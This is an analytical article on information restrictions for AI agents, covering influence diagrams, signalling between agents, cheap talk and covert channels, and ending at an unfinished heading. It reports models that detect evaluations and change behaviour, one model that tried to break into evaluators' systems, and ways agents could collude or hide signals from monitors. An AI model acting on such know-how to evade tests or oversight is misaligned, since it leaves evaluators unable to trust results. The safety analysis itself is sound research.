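# Information restrictions on AI agents, and how communication, side channels and collusion defeat them

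## Withholding a variable from an agent, and the ways it can return

An AI agent is a program that selects actions in pursuit of an objective, and it can base its selection only on the information it receives. A designer who doesn't want an agent's decisions to depend on some variable, such as an applicant's race or whether the current task is a test, can keep that variable out of what the agent observes. This method is called information restriction, and the variable is called a withheld variable. The method requires no change to the agent's objective and no understanding of how the agent reasons, which makes it attractive for systems whose inner workings nobody can read reliably.

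Withholding a variable from an agent works only if the agent cannot learn it another way. Most agents work alongside other agents, software tools, shared files and people, any of which may hold the variable's value. The data the agent is allowed to use can also carry traces of it. Whether a restriction holds therefore depends on the structure of the whole system, and decision theorists have a graphical language for describing that structure.

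### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for an agent's choices, and utility nodes for the reward that the agent tries to maximise. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before it decides. A policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into a decision. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

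Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead used them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave once training has pushed it towards its objective. Researchers still use this framework, for example to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

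In a diagram, withholding a variable means deleting an information link. The deletion may achieve little, because information has other routes. It can even travel against the arrows, as when wet ground is evidence of rain. The rule for tracing these routes is d-separation. Whether a route between two variables is open depends on what the observer already knows and on the pattern of arrows at each node along the way:

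- In a chain such as race → high school → education, the route is open until the observer learns the middle variable. Someone who knows which school a student attended learns nothing more about the student's education from race, provided that race acts only through the school.
- In a fork such as forecast ← weather → grass, the weather connects the forecast with the state of the grass. Here too the route closes once the observer knows the middle variable.
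- In a collider such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake, the rule reverses. Burglars and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other until the alarm rings. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Learning of an effect of the alarm, such as a call from the security company, opens the route too.

One blocked node closes a route. Two variables are d-separated if every route between them is closed, and then neither gives any information about the other in any model with that graph. If any route is open, the variables are statistically dependent in almost every such model. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) cites both results.

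### Value of information and response incentives

V* is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach. The value of information of a variable X for a decision D is V* with the link X → D minus V* without it. This definition applies whether or not the agent already observes X. However, X cannot be an effect of D, because a link from X back to D would then create a loop.

A graph alone often settles whether X can have positive value. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a pencil-and-paper version of the test. The reader marks the decision and everything the agent observes apart from X, then starts at a utility node that the decision can influence and walks backwards along the arrows through unmarked nodes. The walk may turn forwards at any unmarked node, and it may turn backwards again when it reaches a marked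 node while going forwards. If the walk can reach X, some choice of probabilities and rewards gives X positive value. Otherwise, X has no value under any choice.

The running example is a program that recommends a calorie intake from the step count on a fitness tracker. The user's physical activity has value of information, although the program cannot measure it. A walking distance that the tracker calculates from the step count has none, because it adds no information to the step count.

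Response incentives concern what an agent does with the information it has. A policy responds to X if, in some circumstances, forcing X to a different value would change the decision. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a graphical test with three conditions. Arrows must lead from X to something the agent observes and from the decision to a utility node, and that observation must still be informative about that utility when the agent already knows its decision and all its other observations. A response incentive can be welcome, for instance on a shutdown button, but on a withheld variable it means that the restriction has failed.

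The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal policy ignores X. Another optimal policy may still respond to X, for no gain, if a path of arrows still leads from X to the decision. Every policy is unable to respond to X only if there is no such path.

Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives partly because they thought value of information overstated what shapes behaviour. They point out that a pilot whose altimeter has broken beyond repair would still benefit from knowing the altitude, even though the altitude cannot affect what the pilot does. Counting the benefit of unavailable information is useful to a designer who withholds a variable, because the designer needs to know what will happen if the agent regains access to it.

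### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues show how the two measures can give different results, using an imaginary university that predicts applicants' grades with a program. The program is rewarded for accuracy and receives each applicant's gender and high school. Among these applicants, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the education, and the education affects the grade, but gender affects none of these.

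The walk described above goes from accuracy back through grade and education to high school, so high school is worth observing. Gender lies on no open route, and an optimal predictor can ignore it. The program never sees race, but an arrow leads from race to high school and another from high school to the prediction, so there is a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a decision would stay the same if the attribute were different. Every optimal predictor in this example is therefore counterfactually unfair with respect to race.

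The remedy is to take away the program's access to the high school variable. No path of arrows then leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. But race now has value of information. It had none while the program could see the high school, which already contained everything race could contribute. Without that access, the backward walk from accuracy continues past the high school to race.

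| What the predictor observes | Can race have value of information? | Can there be a response incentive on race? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | No | Yes |
| Gender only | Yes | No |
| Gender and race | Yes | Yes |

The designers want the state in the middle row, but it is less secure than it looks. If the program ever received information about race, it would use it, and the unfair behaviour would return. Everitt and colleagues add that an unanticipated correlation between race and something the program observes is enough to cause this. Removing the proxy also makes race itself more useful to the program than it was before.

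These results have limits that matter to anyone relying on a deleted link. The designer must know the causal relationships, and a missing arrow is an assumption that cannot be checked from the graph. The tests give only a yes or no answer, so they cannot rank a strong incentive above a faint one. They are complete for a single decision, but Carey made only partial progress toward a complete test for problems with many decisions. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, leaves open the question of when a system will use one variable as a proxy for another.

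### The audit example

The amounts can be calculated by hand in a smaller problem. An auditor checks each case with probability one half. Agent A knows whether the auditor will check a given case. Agent B handles the case, either carefully or quickly, and must not know whether it will be audited. If B could tell, its work on audited cases would be little evidence of how it handles the others. B earns 1 if it is careful on an audited case or quick on an unaudited one, and 0 otherwise.

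Without the fact, B can only guess. If it is careful with probability q, its expected reward is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is 0.5 for any q. With the fact, it matches its effort to the case every time and earns 1, so the value of information is 0.5. Some recent theory uses a ratio instead of a difference. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) finds a ratio of 2 for a buyer who cannot tell a good car from a lemon, where the two good outcomes likewise call for different actions. B's ratio, 1 to 0.5, is also 2.

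B can benefit from an imperfect clue as long as it is right more than half the time. Suppose the clue matches the truth with probability p, where p is at least one half, in both audited and unaudited cases. If B follows the clue, its average reward is p. A clue that is right four times in five therefore raises B's average reward from 0.5 to 0.8.

In the diagram, arrows run from the audit and from B's decision to B's reward, but no arrows lead from the audit to B's decision. B is thus like the grade predictor after high school was removed from its inputs. B's behaviour cannot depend on the audit, though its best expected reward would double if it could. The audit is useful to B because of how B is rewarded. If B earned 1 for care on every case and nothing for speed, the audit would have no value to it and there would be little reason to hide it. Designers withhold a fact when they cannot,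 or do not want to, remove the agent's use for it.

### Three ways back

An agent can infer a withheld variable from correlated data without anyone's help. B is never told about the audit, but perhaps it sees that some cases come from large clients or arrive a little late, as audited cases tend to. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues explain that when a fact an agent lacks has positive value, this usually means that in practice the agent may partly infer the fact from what it has, as the calorie program infers physical activity from steps.

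Whether an agent tries to recover a withheld variable, and how hard it tries, depends on its objective as well as its data. The same paper discusses a well-known case from Berkeley, where the university admitted a higher share of men than of women because women had applied to more competitive departments. It compares two hypothetical universities that both look at an applicant's choice of department. One uses the choice to fit the right number of students into each department, while the other uses it to covertly skew the student body by gender. Both have the same inputs, but only the second has a use for gender, and it may infer gender from the choice of department.

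A response-incentive test can miss this kind of leak. Suppose large clients attract audits and B can see a client's size. Size then influences both the audit and B's choice, but the audit has no causal effect on that choice. An experimenter who switched audits on and off at random would see no change in B's behaviour. Yet in ordinary operation, B would be careful on most audited cases and quick on most others.

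Unintended relay happens when an agent, tool, store or person that has the fact inadvertently passes it on. A might record the audit in a shared log for its own purposes, and B might read the log. A search tool might return the auditor's calendar. In the diagram, this adds a node between the audit and B's decision, restoring the deleted link as a two-step path. B may also take an active part, like the poker player Everitt and colleagues mention who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. In that case, the model of the game had left out an available observation.

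In deliberate signalling, unlike relay, A chooses an action because of what B will learn from it. A has a reason to do this if it gains from B's success. The signal may be open, such as a plain sentence in a message, or hidden in a message that looks ordinary to an observer, which is called steganography. The audit is a single yes-or-no fact, so the channel only needs to carry one bit.

Closing the shared log stops an accidental leak through it, but if A profits from informing B, A has a reason to find another route. Everitt and colleagues explain that one can analyse a single agent among several by holding every other agent's policy fixed, but that this is not always appropriate because the others adapt. The method works well enough for an accidental leak through a log, but not for a partner that changes its messages once B has learned to read them. When other agents adapt, more information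 can even lower an agent's expected reward, for example when an adversary knows about it and becomes more cautious.

### Designs that rely on withholding

The most consequential current use of the method is in safety testing. Developers test a model before release and try to keep it from knowing which interactions are tests, for the same reason that B must not know about audits. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

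*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models can infer the withheld fact. Twelve models were given 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues treat ability under direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The scores measure that ability only if the models answered honestly.

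A model may not mention what it has inferred. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But spontaneous remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who watched only for such remarks would have concluded that the restriction was working better.

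Whether models use the fact is a separate question, and the evidence on it is newer and thinner. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut and, in some runs, added an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, at 53% with the line and 57% without it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers one environment. Still, the experiment is close to a direct test of the middle row of the table above, because it supplies the withheld variable and measures whether behaviour changes. The same restriction can therefore matter for one model and make almost no difference for its predecessor.

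Anthropic's investigation supports the same conclusion for a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic published neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so readers cannot correct the safety results for it.

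One approach is to remove the clues that tell a model it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares handcrafted tests with tests that imitate real use. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in simulated use stayed within 2.6 times those in actual use, and on two of the three they were far closer to actual use than to any group of handcrafted tests. Simulation therefore reduces the difference in what the model can infer, but does not eliminate it.

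Evaluators also keep their own systems out of reach of the model under test, since those systems can hold solutions or scoring rules. This restriction has to withstand an agent that searches for the withheld information. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert, and no information leaked.

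A proposed design called the counterfactual oracle applies the same idea in the opposite direction, by withholding an agent's answer from the world. It is meant to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a trusted system that forecasts a company's bankruptcy may cause it. In the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a coin toss follows each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward, whether or not the answer is right. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later scores it against the facts. The system can therefore influence the world only when doing so can't increase its reward. The design fails if anyone reads an answer after tails, because that answer can then affect the world and the reward.

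Withholding information from an AI can also make it less safe, even when the information stays hidden. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI that may act on its own or defer to a human who can switch it off, where each may know things the other does not. It proves that in some versions of the game, giving the AI less information makes it defer less often under optimal play, so it acts without permission more often.

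## Influence diagrams with several agents: when one gains by telling another

The audit diagram in the previous section contained only one decision, made by agent B. Agent A, which knows whether the auditor will check a case, appeared only as a possible source of that information for B. This is adequate for modelling an accidental leak, but an agent that chooses what to pass on needs its own decision node and a utility node for what it gains.

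A multi-agent influence diagram is an influence diagram in which every decision node and every utility node belongs to a particular agent. The arrows mean the same as in an ordinary influence diagram. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced these diagrams in 2001 as a compact way of writing down games. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) compares the types of diagram on a problem with an adversary, and only the multi-agent version treats the adversary's behaviour as a strategic choice.

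With several agents, the best policy for one usually depends on what the others do. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game may have many equilibria, which may give the agents very different rewards.

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one agent can infer a hidden variable from another's action, without any message. A worker, who is by nature either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A company's hiring algorithm observes whether the worker went, but not the worker's temperament, which is the only thing about the worker that the company cares about. University is harder for a lazy person, so attendance can be evidence of temperament. The algorithm may therefore respond to temperament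 even though the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision.

### Four reasons to care about a choice

Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, asked what must be true of a diagram for an agent to care which action it takes. An agent cares if, for at least one thing it might observe, two of its actions lead to different expected rewards. Pfeffer and Gal found four patterns of arrows that can produce such a difference:

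- Direct effect: the action changes the agent's own reward without passing through anybody else's decision.
- Manipulation: A's action changes B's reward, B sees the action, and B's response affects A. An employer who offers a bonus for effort is an example.
- Signalling: A knows something that B would like to know, and picks an action from which B will infer it, because B's response then suits A.
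- Revealing or denying: A's action makes some variable easier or harder for B to observe. A need not know the variable itself.

The last pattern matters to a designer who hides the audit from both A and B. If A controls access to the auditor's calendar and gains when B succeeds, A has a reason to give B access, even if A never reads the calendar.

Pfeffer and Gal proved that, under one assumption about how agents behave, at least one of the four patterns is present whenever an agent cares about a decision. They also proved a partial converse, that where a pattern is present, some choice of probabilities and rewards makes the agent care. A pattern in the graph therefore shows that an agent could have a motive, but whether it does depends on the actual probabilities and rewards.

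The analysis assumes that agents play well-distinguishing strategies, in which an agent treats two observations differently only if the difference affects its reward. Restricting agents to such strategies always leaves at least one Nash equilibrium, but it can remove others. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) analyses a card game in which the restriction removes an equilibrium that is better for one player and no worse for the other two.

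The assumption excludes agents that share information out of habit rather than for gain, and these agents matter for information restrictions. Suppose A's reward doesn't depend on B. A then loses nothing by telling B about every audit, so a policy of doing so can be part of an equilibrium, but it isn't well-distinguishing. The theorem therefore gives no protection against such an agent, and a language model trained to be forthcoming may well be one.

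### The conditions for signalling

Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, turn the patterns into a procedure that a computer can run on a graph. For A to signal a variable C to B, four conditions must hold together:

1. Arrows lead from A's decision to B's decision without passing through another decision, so that B observes A's action or some consequence of it.
2. Arrows lead from B's decision to A's utility, so that A has a stake in what B does.
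3. An open route connects C, which lies upstream of A's decision, with B's utility. The rules of d-separation apply, and the set of known variables is everything B observes apart from the consequences of A's action.
4. An open route connects C with A's own utility, given what A observes apart from the effects of C.

Any decision along these routes must have a reasoning pattern of its own. Without one, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another and could choose at random, in which case its action would pass on no information.

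The card game shows why the fourth condition, the least obvious one, is needed. A sees whether a card is high, medium or low and says something about it to B, who wins $10 for guessing it correctly. In this version, A receives $10 if B guesses high, $5 for medium and $2 for low, whatever the card is. (The full game has a third player, who doesn't affect the point.) A has a stake in B's guess and knows what B wants to know, but A always wants B to guess high. A therefore has no reason to let its report depend on the card, so B has no reason to rely on it.

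The procedure runs in polynomial time, and anyone can apply it to a proposed system. The open-source library *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) finds reasoning patterns in multi-agent diagrams, and value of information and response incentives in single-agent ones. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, propose a use close to a system designer's concerns. They imagine an intelligence agency whose members summarise reports for their superiors, and in which two members may secretly be working together against it. The members to suspect first are those whose decisions involve manipulation, signalling, or revealing and denying. The pattern also shows which variable a suspect might falsify, and the analyst doesn't need to know anybody's exact rewards.

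### What cutting the link does to A

The following derivation is new and applies these definitions to the audit, with B's rewards as before. A sees whether the case is up for audit and can send B a message without penalty. A also receives the same reward as B, as it would if both were rewarded for the team's result.

Suppose the message is right with probability q ≥ 1/2 in both kinds of case. If B cannot see the fact, the message works like the imperfect clue in the previous section, and B earns q by believing it. The message changes nothing if B can see the fact.

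| | Expected reward without a message | Expected reward with a message | What the message adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B sees the fact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The designer has cut the link | 0.5 | q | q − 0.5 |

A gains nothing by telling B about the audit while the link is in place, but the designer gives A a motive to tell B by cutting it. A perfect relay (q = 1) is worth 0.5 to A, which equals the value of information that B lost.

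The equality doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Let V₁ be B's best expected reward with the link and V₀ its best expected reward without it. A perfect relay gives B the same information as the link, so the gain is V₁ − V₀, which is the definition of the value of information. A noisy relay cannot be worth more. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes David Blackwell's proven result that adding noise to an observation never helps a single decision-maker who uses it well. Two agents with one reward can at best match a single decision-maker who has all their observations, so the limit applies to them as well. A variable's value of information is therefore the most that the members of such a team can gain by relaying it.

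If A receives only a share s of B's reward, it gains s(q − 0.5) per case. With a tenth of the reward and a perfect relay (q = 1), A gains 0.05. A's motive shrinks in proportion to its share, but if sending messages doesn't reduce A's reward, any share above zero leaves it some motive.

Control engineers have a version of the same result for teams, which they define as groups of decision-makers with a single shared objective. *Dynamic Teams and Decentralized Control Problems with Substitutable Actions* (2016) calls a team's information structure partially nested if, whenever one member's decision affects what another member observes, the second knows everything the first knows. *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (2012) notes that a special case of this structure has no signalling incentive. The audit team is partially nested while B sees the fact, since A knows nothing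 else. Once the designer cuts the link, A can still affect what B observes but knows something B doesn't, so the team is no longer partially nested.

The classic example of a team that doesn't meet that condition is a problem Hans Witsenhausen analysed in 1968, in which two decision-makers act one after the other. The best policies turned out to be far more complicated than expected, because the first decision-maker has a reason to encode information in its action for the second to read. As *On Optimal Causal Coding of Partially Observed Markov Sources* (2010) explains, members of such teams may communicate through their control actions. Without any message channel, A could, for example, signal which cases are audited by handing them to B first. Partial nesting, also known as a quasi-classical information structure, is still in use. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical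 Information Structures* (2026) applies it to agents that learn to communicate.

A motive to relay information doesn't guarantee that an agent will relay it. Even when A and B share all their goals, A may send random messages and B may ignore them, and neither can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes two conditions that agents must meet to leave it. The speaker's messages must carry information about the state, measured as the mutual information between messages and state, and they must have a causal effect on what the listener does. Agents that share a language have a great advantage from the start, since A can write "this one will be audited" and B needs no practice to understand it.

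### A lemma that appears to rule this out

In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos and Pfeffer state a lemma that removing arrows from a diagram never gives a decision a reasoning pattern it lacked before. This conflicts with the derivation, because removing one arrow in the audit example does give a decision a new pattern.

When the diagram has an arrow from the audit to B, B's observation of the audit closes the route from the audit to B's utility, so the third condition for signalling fails. The other patterns are also absent, because A's message can affect A's reward only through B's decision, doesn't change B's reward for any action, and makes no other variable easier to observe. Without the arrow, B's observations don't close the route, so all four conditions hold and A has a signalling motive.

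The gap is in one step of the proof. Antos and Pfeffer consider a pattern that is absent because an observed node blocks one of its routes. They argue that the node will still block the route after the deletion, because the deletion removes an arrow but no nodes. This assumes that the set of blocking nodes is fixed. But their procedure builds that set from the variables that B observes, and the audit was in it only because of the arrow that the designer deleted. The proof works for deletions that leave every blocking set unchanged, but withholding a variable changes a blocking set.

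The algorithm in the same paper would never create this situation. It removes an information link only if the agent has no use for the information, or if nothing the agent does at that decision affects its reward. A designer who withholds a useful variable removes a link that the algorithm would keep. Even if the test for reasoning patterns found no problem in the original system, that result doesn't carry over to the restricted one. The designer therefore needs to run the test again for every agent that can still see the variable.

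### When the agents' rewards differ

A and B rarely want exactly the same thing, and the difference limits what A can credibly tell B. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out by how much. In its model, a sender knows a number, and the receiver picks an action that affects the welfare of both. The messages in the version below are cheap talk, meaning that sending one doesn't itself change either party's payoff and the sender is free to lie.

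In the usual example, a state m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. B chooses a number y and loses (y − m)², so it wants y to equal m. A loses (y − m − b)², so it wants y to exceed m by b, the bias. If B believed A's reports, A would exaggerate by b. B would then discount the reports, and exact reporting would break down. A can still report coarsely, by dividing the range into intervals and revealing only which interval contains the state.

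Two requirements limit the number of intervals. B's best response to hearing an interval is its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, A must be indifferent between the two messages, so the boundary plus b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

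| Bias b | Most messages that B can tell apart | Share of B's expected loss that they remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

With a bias of 0.05, the three intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so A can be fairly precise about low states but only vague about high ones. Even so, the three messages remove four fifths of B's loss. When the bias is 0.25 or more, there is only one message, and it carries no information.

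A small conflict of interest makes reports of a measurement less precise, but even a moderate one may not reduce leaks of a yes-or-no fact such as the audit. Suppose that A receives 1 when B's effort matches the case, plus a bonus k whenever B is careful. On an audited case, both parts of this payoff favour care. On an unaudited case, A gets 1 if B is quick and k if B is careful, so it prefers B to know the truth as long as k is below 1. Up to that point, A can report every case honestly and B can believe every report. Above it, A wants B to be careful on every case, so B learns nothing from its reports.

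Withholding information from an agent also affects how much A can tell it. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model some imperfect information of its own and found that this can make the sender's reports less informative, so taking such information away can make them more informative. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) reports that when a sender and a receiver have conflicting incentives, the sender's signals serve the sender's interests if the receiver's own observations are poor, and the receiver's interests if they are good. An agent that cannot see a variable depends more on agents that can, and that dependence may matter more to the designer than the leak.

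When A and B have separate rewards, the value of information to B is no longer a reliable guide to A's motive for sharing it. Bertschinger and colleagues use a market with two competing manufacturers to show how information can hurt the firm that receives it. There are no production costs, and the price equals one minus total output. If both firms choose their output at once, each earns 1/9. If the second firm sees the first one's choice before making its own, the first can commit to a large output and the second has to cut back, so the first earns 1/8 and the second only 1/16. The first firm therefore gains by making sure its rival gets the information, even though the rival would be better off without it. A designer who looked only for information that B would want would miss this motive.

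### Changing the rewards

A designer can intervene on any of the signalling conditions, three of which involve rewards. One option, mentioned in the previous section, is rewarding B for care on every case. The audit then does not affect B's reward, so the third condition fails. This is the most thorough remedy, because B has no use for the fact whoever supplies it, but it is available only if the designer can specify the wanted behaviour directly.

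A second option is to reward A only for its own work, which removes the stake described in the second condition. A third is to set the agents against each other. Antos and Pfeffer point out that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, rational players have no reason to signal anything of interest or to believe such a signal. An A that gains from B's mistakes will not help B spot audits, but it will not help B with anything else either.

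The designer can also keep the shared reward and penalize A for relaying. If a monitor catches a relay with probability d and the penalty is f, A benefits from a perfect relay when its share of the 0.5 gain exceeds d × f. If A shares B's reward in full and the monitor catches one relay in ten, the penalty must exceed 5, five times the most B can earn on a case, to deter A. Hiding the message lowers d, so a penalty that deters an open relay may not deter a concealed one.

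Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building advanced AI as a set of bounded services, made the general case for remedies of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was answering the worry that highly capable systems, set to check one another, would collude to deceive the people relying on them. Drexler argued that designers can avoid this because they control the conditions that make collusion possible. They can give the systems different goals, use them for one-off tasks, limit their contact, and build them from diverse models.

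Three of these measures correspond to arrows in a diagram. Giving the agents different goals removes A's stake in B's decision, limiting contact removes the path from A's action to B's observation, and assigning one-off tasks removes rewards in later rounds, which can be the whole motive for a signal. In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* (2009), Antos and Pfeffer describe a repeated game in which one player decides how many resources to give another, whose aims the giver does not know. A recipient who shares the giver's aims benefits from revealing this early, because the giver may then be more generous in later rounds, while a recipient with other aims benefits from hiding them. If the game had only one round, the recipient would move last, so a signal could not affect any later decision by the giver.

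Diversity among the systems makes it less likely that two of them will settle on the same private code, or reach the same equilibrium without discussing it. It does little to stop one system from relaying information to another in plain English, which requires no private code.

The main objection to Drexler's programme is that useful teams need shared goals. The arrow from B's decision to A's reward, which gives A a reason to leak the audit, also gives it a reason to warn B about a bug, explain a confusing file or correct a mistake. Suppose A knows a second fact that B is allowed to have, and that the fact would raise B's reward by v. If A receives a share s of B's reward, it gains sv by passing the fact on. Setting s to zero removes the motive to help along with the motive to leak. To reward only the permitted message, the designer has to read what the agents send and recognise a forbidden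 fact even in disguise. Limits on contact have the same drawback, because they stop both kinds of message.

The objection is strongest when the agents must produce work jointly. If the designer can score the parts separately, two agents can work on one project without sharing a reward. For example, one might schedule cases and be rewarded for a punctual schedule, while the other handles the cases and is rewarded for quality. Rewards are naturally separate in Drexler's original proposal, which concerned systems that answer questions and check each other's answers. A group of agents building one piece of software, with a single score for whether the program works, is much further from the conditions he described. Experiments are needed to determine whether shared feedback makes real models collude.

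### Links that the diagram's author left out

Multi-agent diagrams have the same limits as single-agent ones, including tests that cannot distinguish a strong motive from a faint one. Antos and Pfeffer add that a diagram may contain a signalling pattern even when the payoffs and probabilities lead A to choose the same action whatever it knows, so that B learns nothing from watching. An analyst who has these numbers can easily calculate a signal's value. Antos and Pfeffer's 2009 paper measures it as the extra reward the sender obtains by changing the receiver's beliefs, which is how q − 0.5 was calculated above. They gave people advice based on such scores in the repeated game, and those who used it scored 37% higher on average than those who had no access to it or chose not to use it. Because players decided for themselves whether to consult the advice, differences between the players may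 explain part of the gap.

A diagram also doesn't show how much A's action can express. An arrow from A to B looks the same whether A can write B a page of text or only choose between two buttons, and in the audit case two buttons are enough for A to signal B.

Wrongly omitted arrows are the most serious problem, because every reassuring result depends on some arrow being absent. If the audit diagram has no path from A to B, the first condition fails and the theorem implies that A has no reason to signal. But the agents may still share a folder, a search tool, or a human supervisor who forwards messages. A designer may also draw separate utility nodes for A and B even though training scored them on their joint output. Neither omission is visible in the graph.

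If an analyst is unsure how a system is connected, a cautious diagram includes every channel that might exist between the agents but gives B only the observations it is certain to have. An extra arrow from something A can change to something B can see may reveal a motive that the diagram did not show before. An extra arrow from the audit to B hides A's motive for passing on the fact, because in that diagram B already knows it.

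## Confinement theory: how little must leak to do harm

An influence diagram shows that A can affect what B sees, but not how much information A can send B that way. Computer security researchers have studied this amount since the 1970s, when shared computers began to run one person's programs on another person's confidential data. They first looked for ways to eliminate leaks, and then for ways to measure the leaks that remained.

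### Lampson's bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else. The confinement problem is how to run the program so that it can send information only to that customer, and not to the program's owner or anyone else. A leak usually leaves no trace, whereas a wrong answer at least gives the customer evidence for a complaint.

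The operating system can stop the program from writing to its owner's files or sending its owner messages. But the owner expects payment, so must receive a copy of the bill. If the program calculates the bill, the exact amount can depend on the customer's secret, and an owner who knows what to look for can recover part of the secret from it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program running at the same time can detect the slowdown. Paths like these are called covert channels, meaning that they carry information they were not designed to carry.

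Lampson proposed two remedies. The first removes the channel by letting the customer determine everything that goes into it. The customer calculates the bill from the owner's published prices, and the owner can reject the job if the bill is wrong. To remove the channel through the computer's workload, the operating system would have to hold the program to a pattern the customer chose, for instance by slowing it down or adding needless disk reads. Because this can make the system much less efficient, the second, more efficient remedy is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

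Most AI agents would break some of Lampson's rules. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, so an agent with a notebook breaks this rule. Any untrusted program it calls must also be confined, so an agent can't hand part of its task to an untrusted, unconfined agent. Forbidding a program to call anything would be safe, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical". He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

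### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, precisely defined a system with no leak. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another group, G′, if deleting all of G's commands from any possible sequence of commands does not change the output that G′ sees. SRI, the research institute where both worked, credits this idea with providing a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

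In the audit example, suppose that A is the only member of G and B the only member of G′. Noninterference then requires B to see the same things whatever A does, including the order in which cases arrive and, if B has a clock, how long they take. B would then learn nothing from A, even if A had much to gain by telling B about audits and the two had agreed on a code in advance.

The guarantee applies only within the modeled system. Goguen and Meseguer assume that users receive information only through the modeled outputs, and they exclude facts that a user infers from permitted information. B could still guess from the size of the client which cases will be audited.

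Useful systems rarely satisfy noninterference, because cooperation usually requires one party to affect what another sees. If A may write to B in its own words after seeing the audit, the condition fails even if A never mentions the audit. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) shows that a simple acknowledgement can break it. In the paper's example, a payroll program with secret data reads employees' hours from a less secret record, and the system then resets the hours to zero. If the system waits for the payroll program to report that it has finished, the program can signal by varying the delay.

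A version without this leak replies at once, before the payroll program has done anything. The reply therefore doesn't confirm that the request arrived, and the less secret side may reset the hours before the payroll program has calculated the pay. Keeping old copies of the hours helps only until the system runs short of storage and deletes them. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that covert channels can never be completely eliminated from many practical high-security systems. AI agents that divide up a job also need to know when another agent has finished its part.

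### When the secret's holder can choose its inputs

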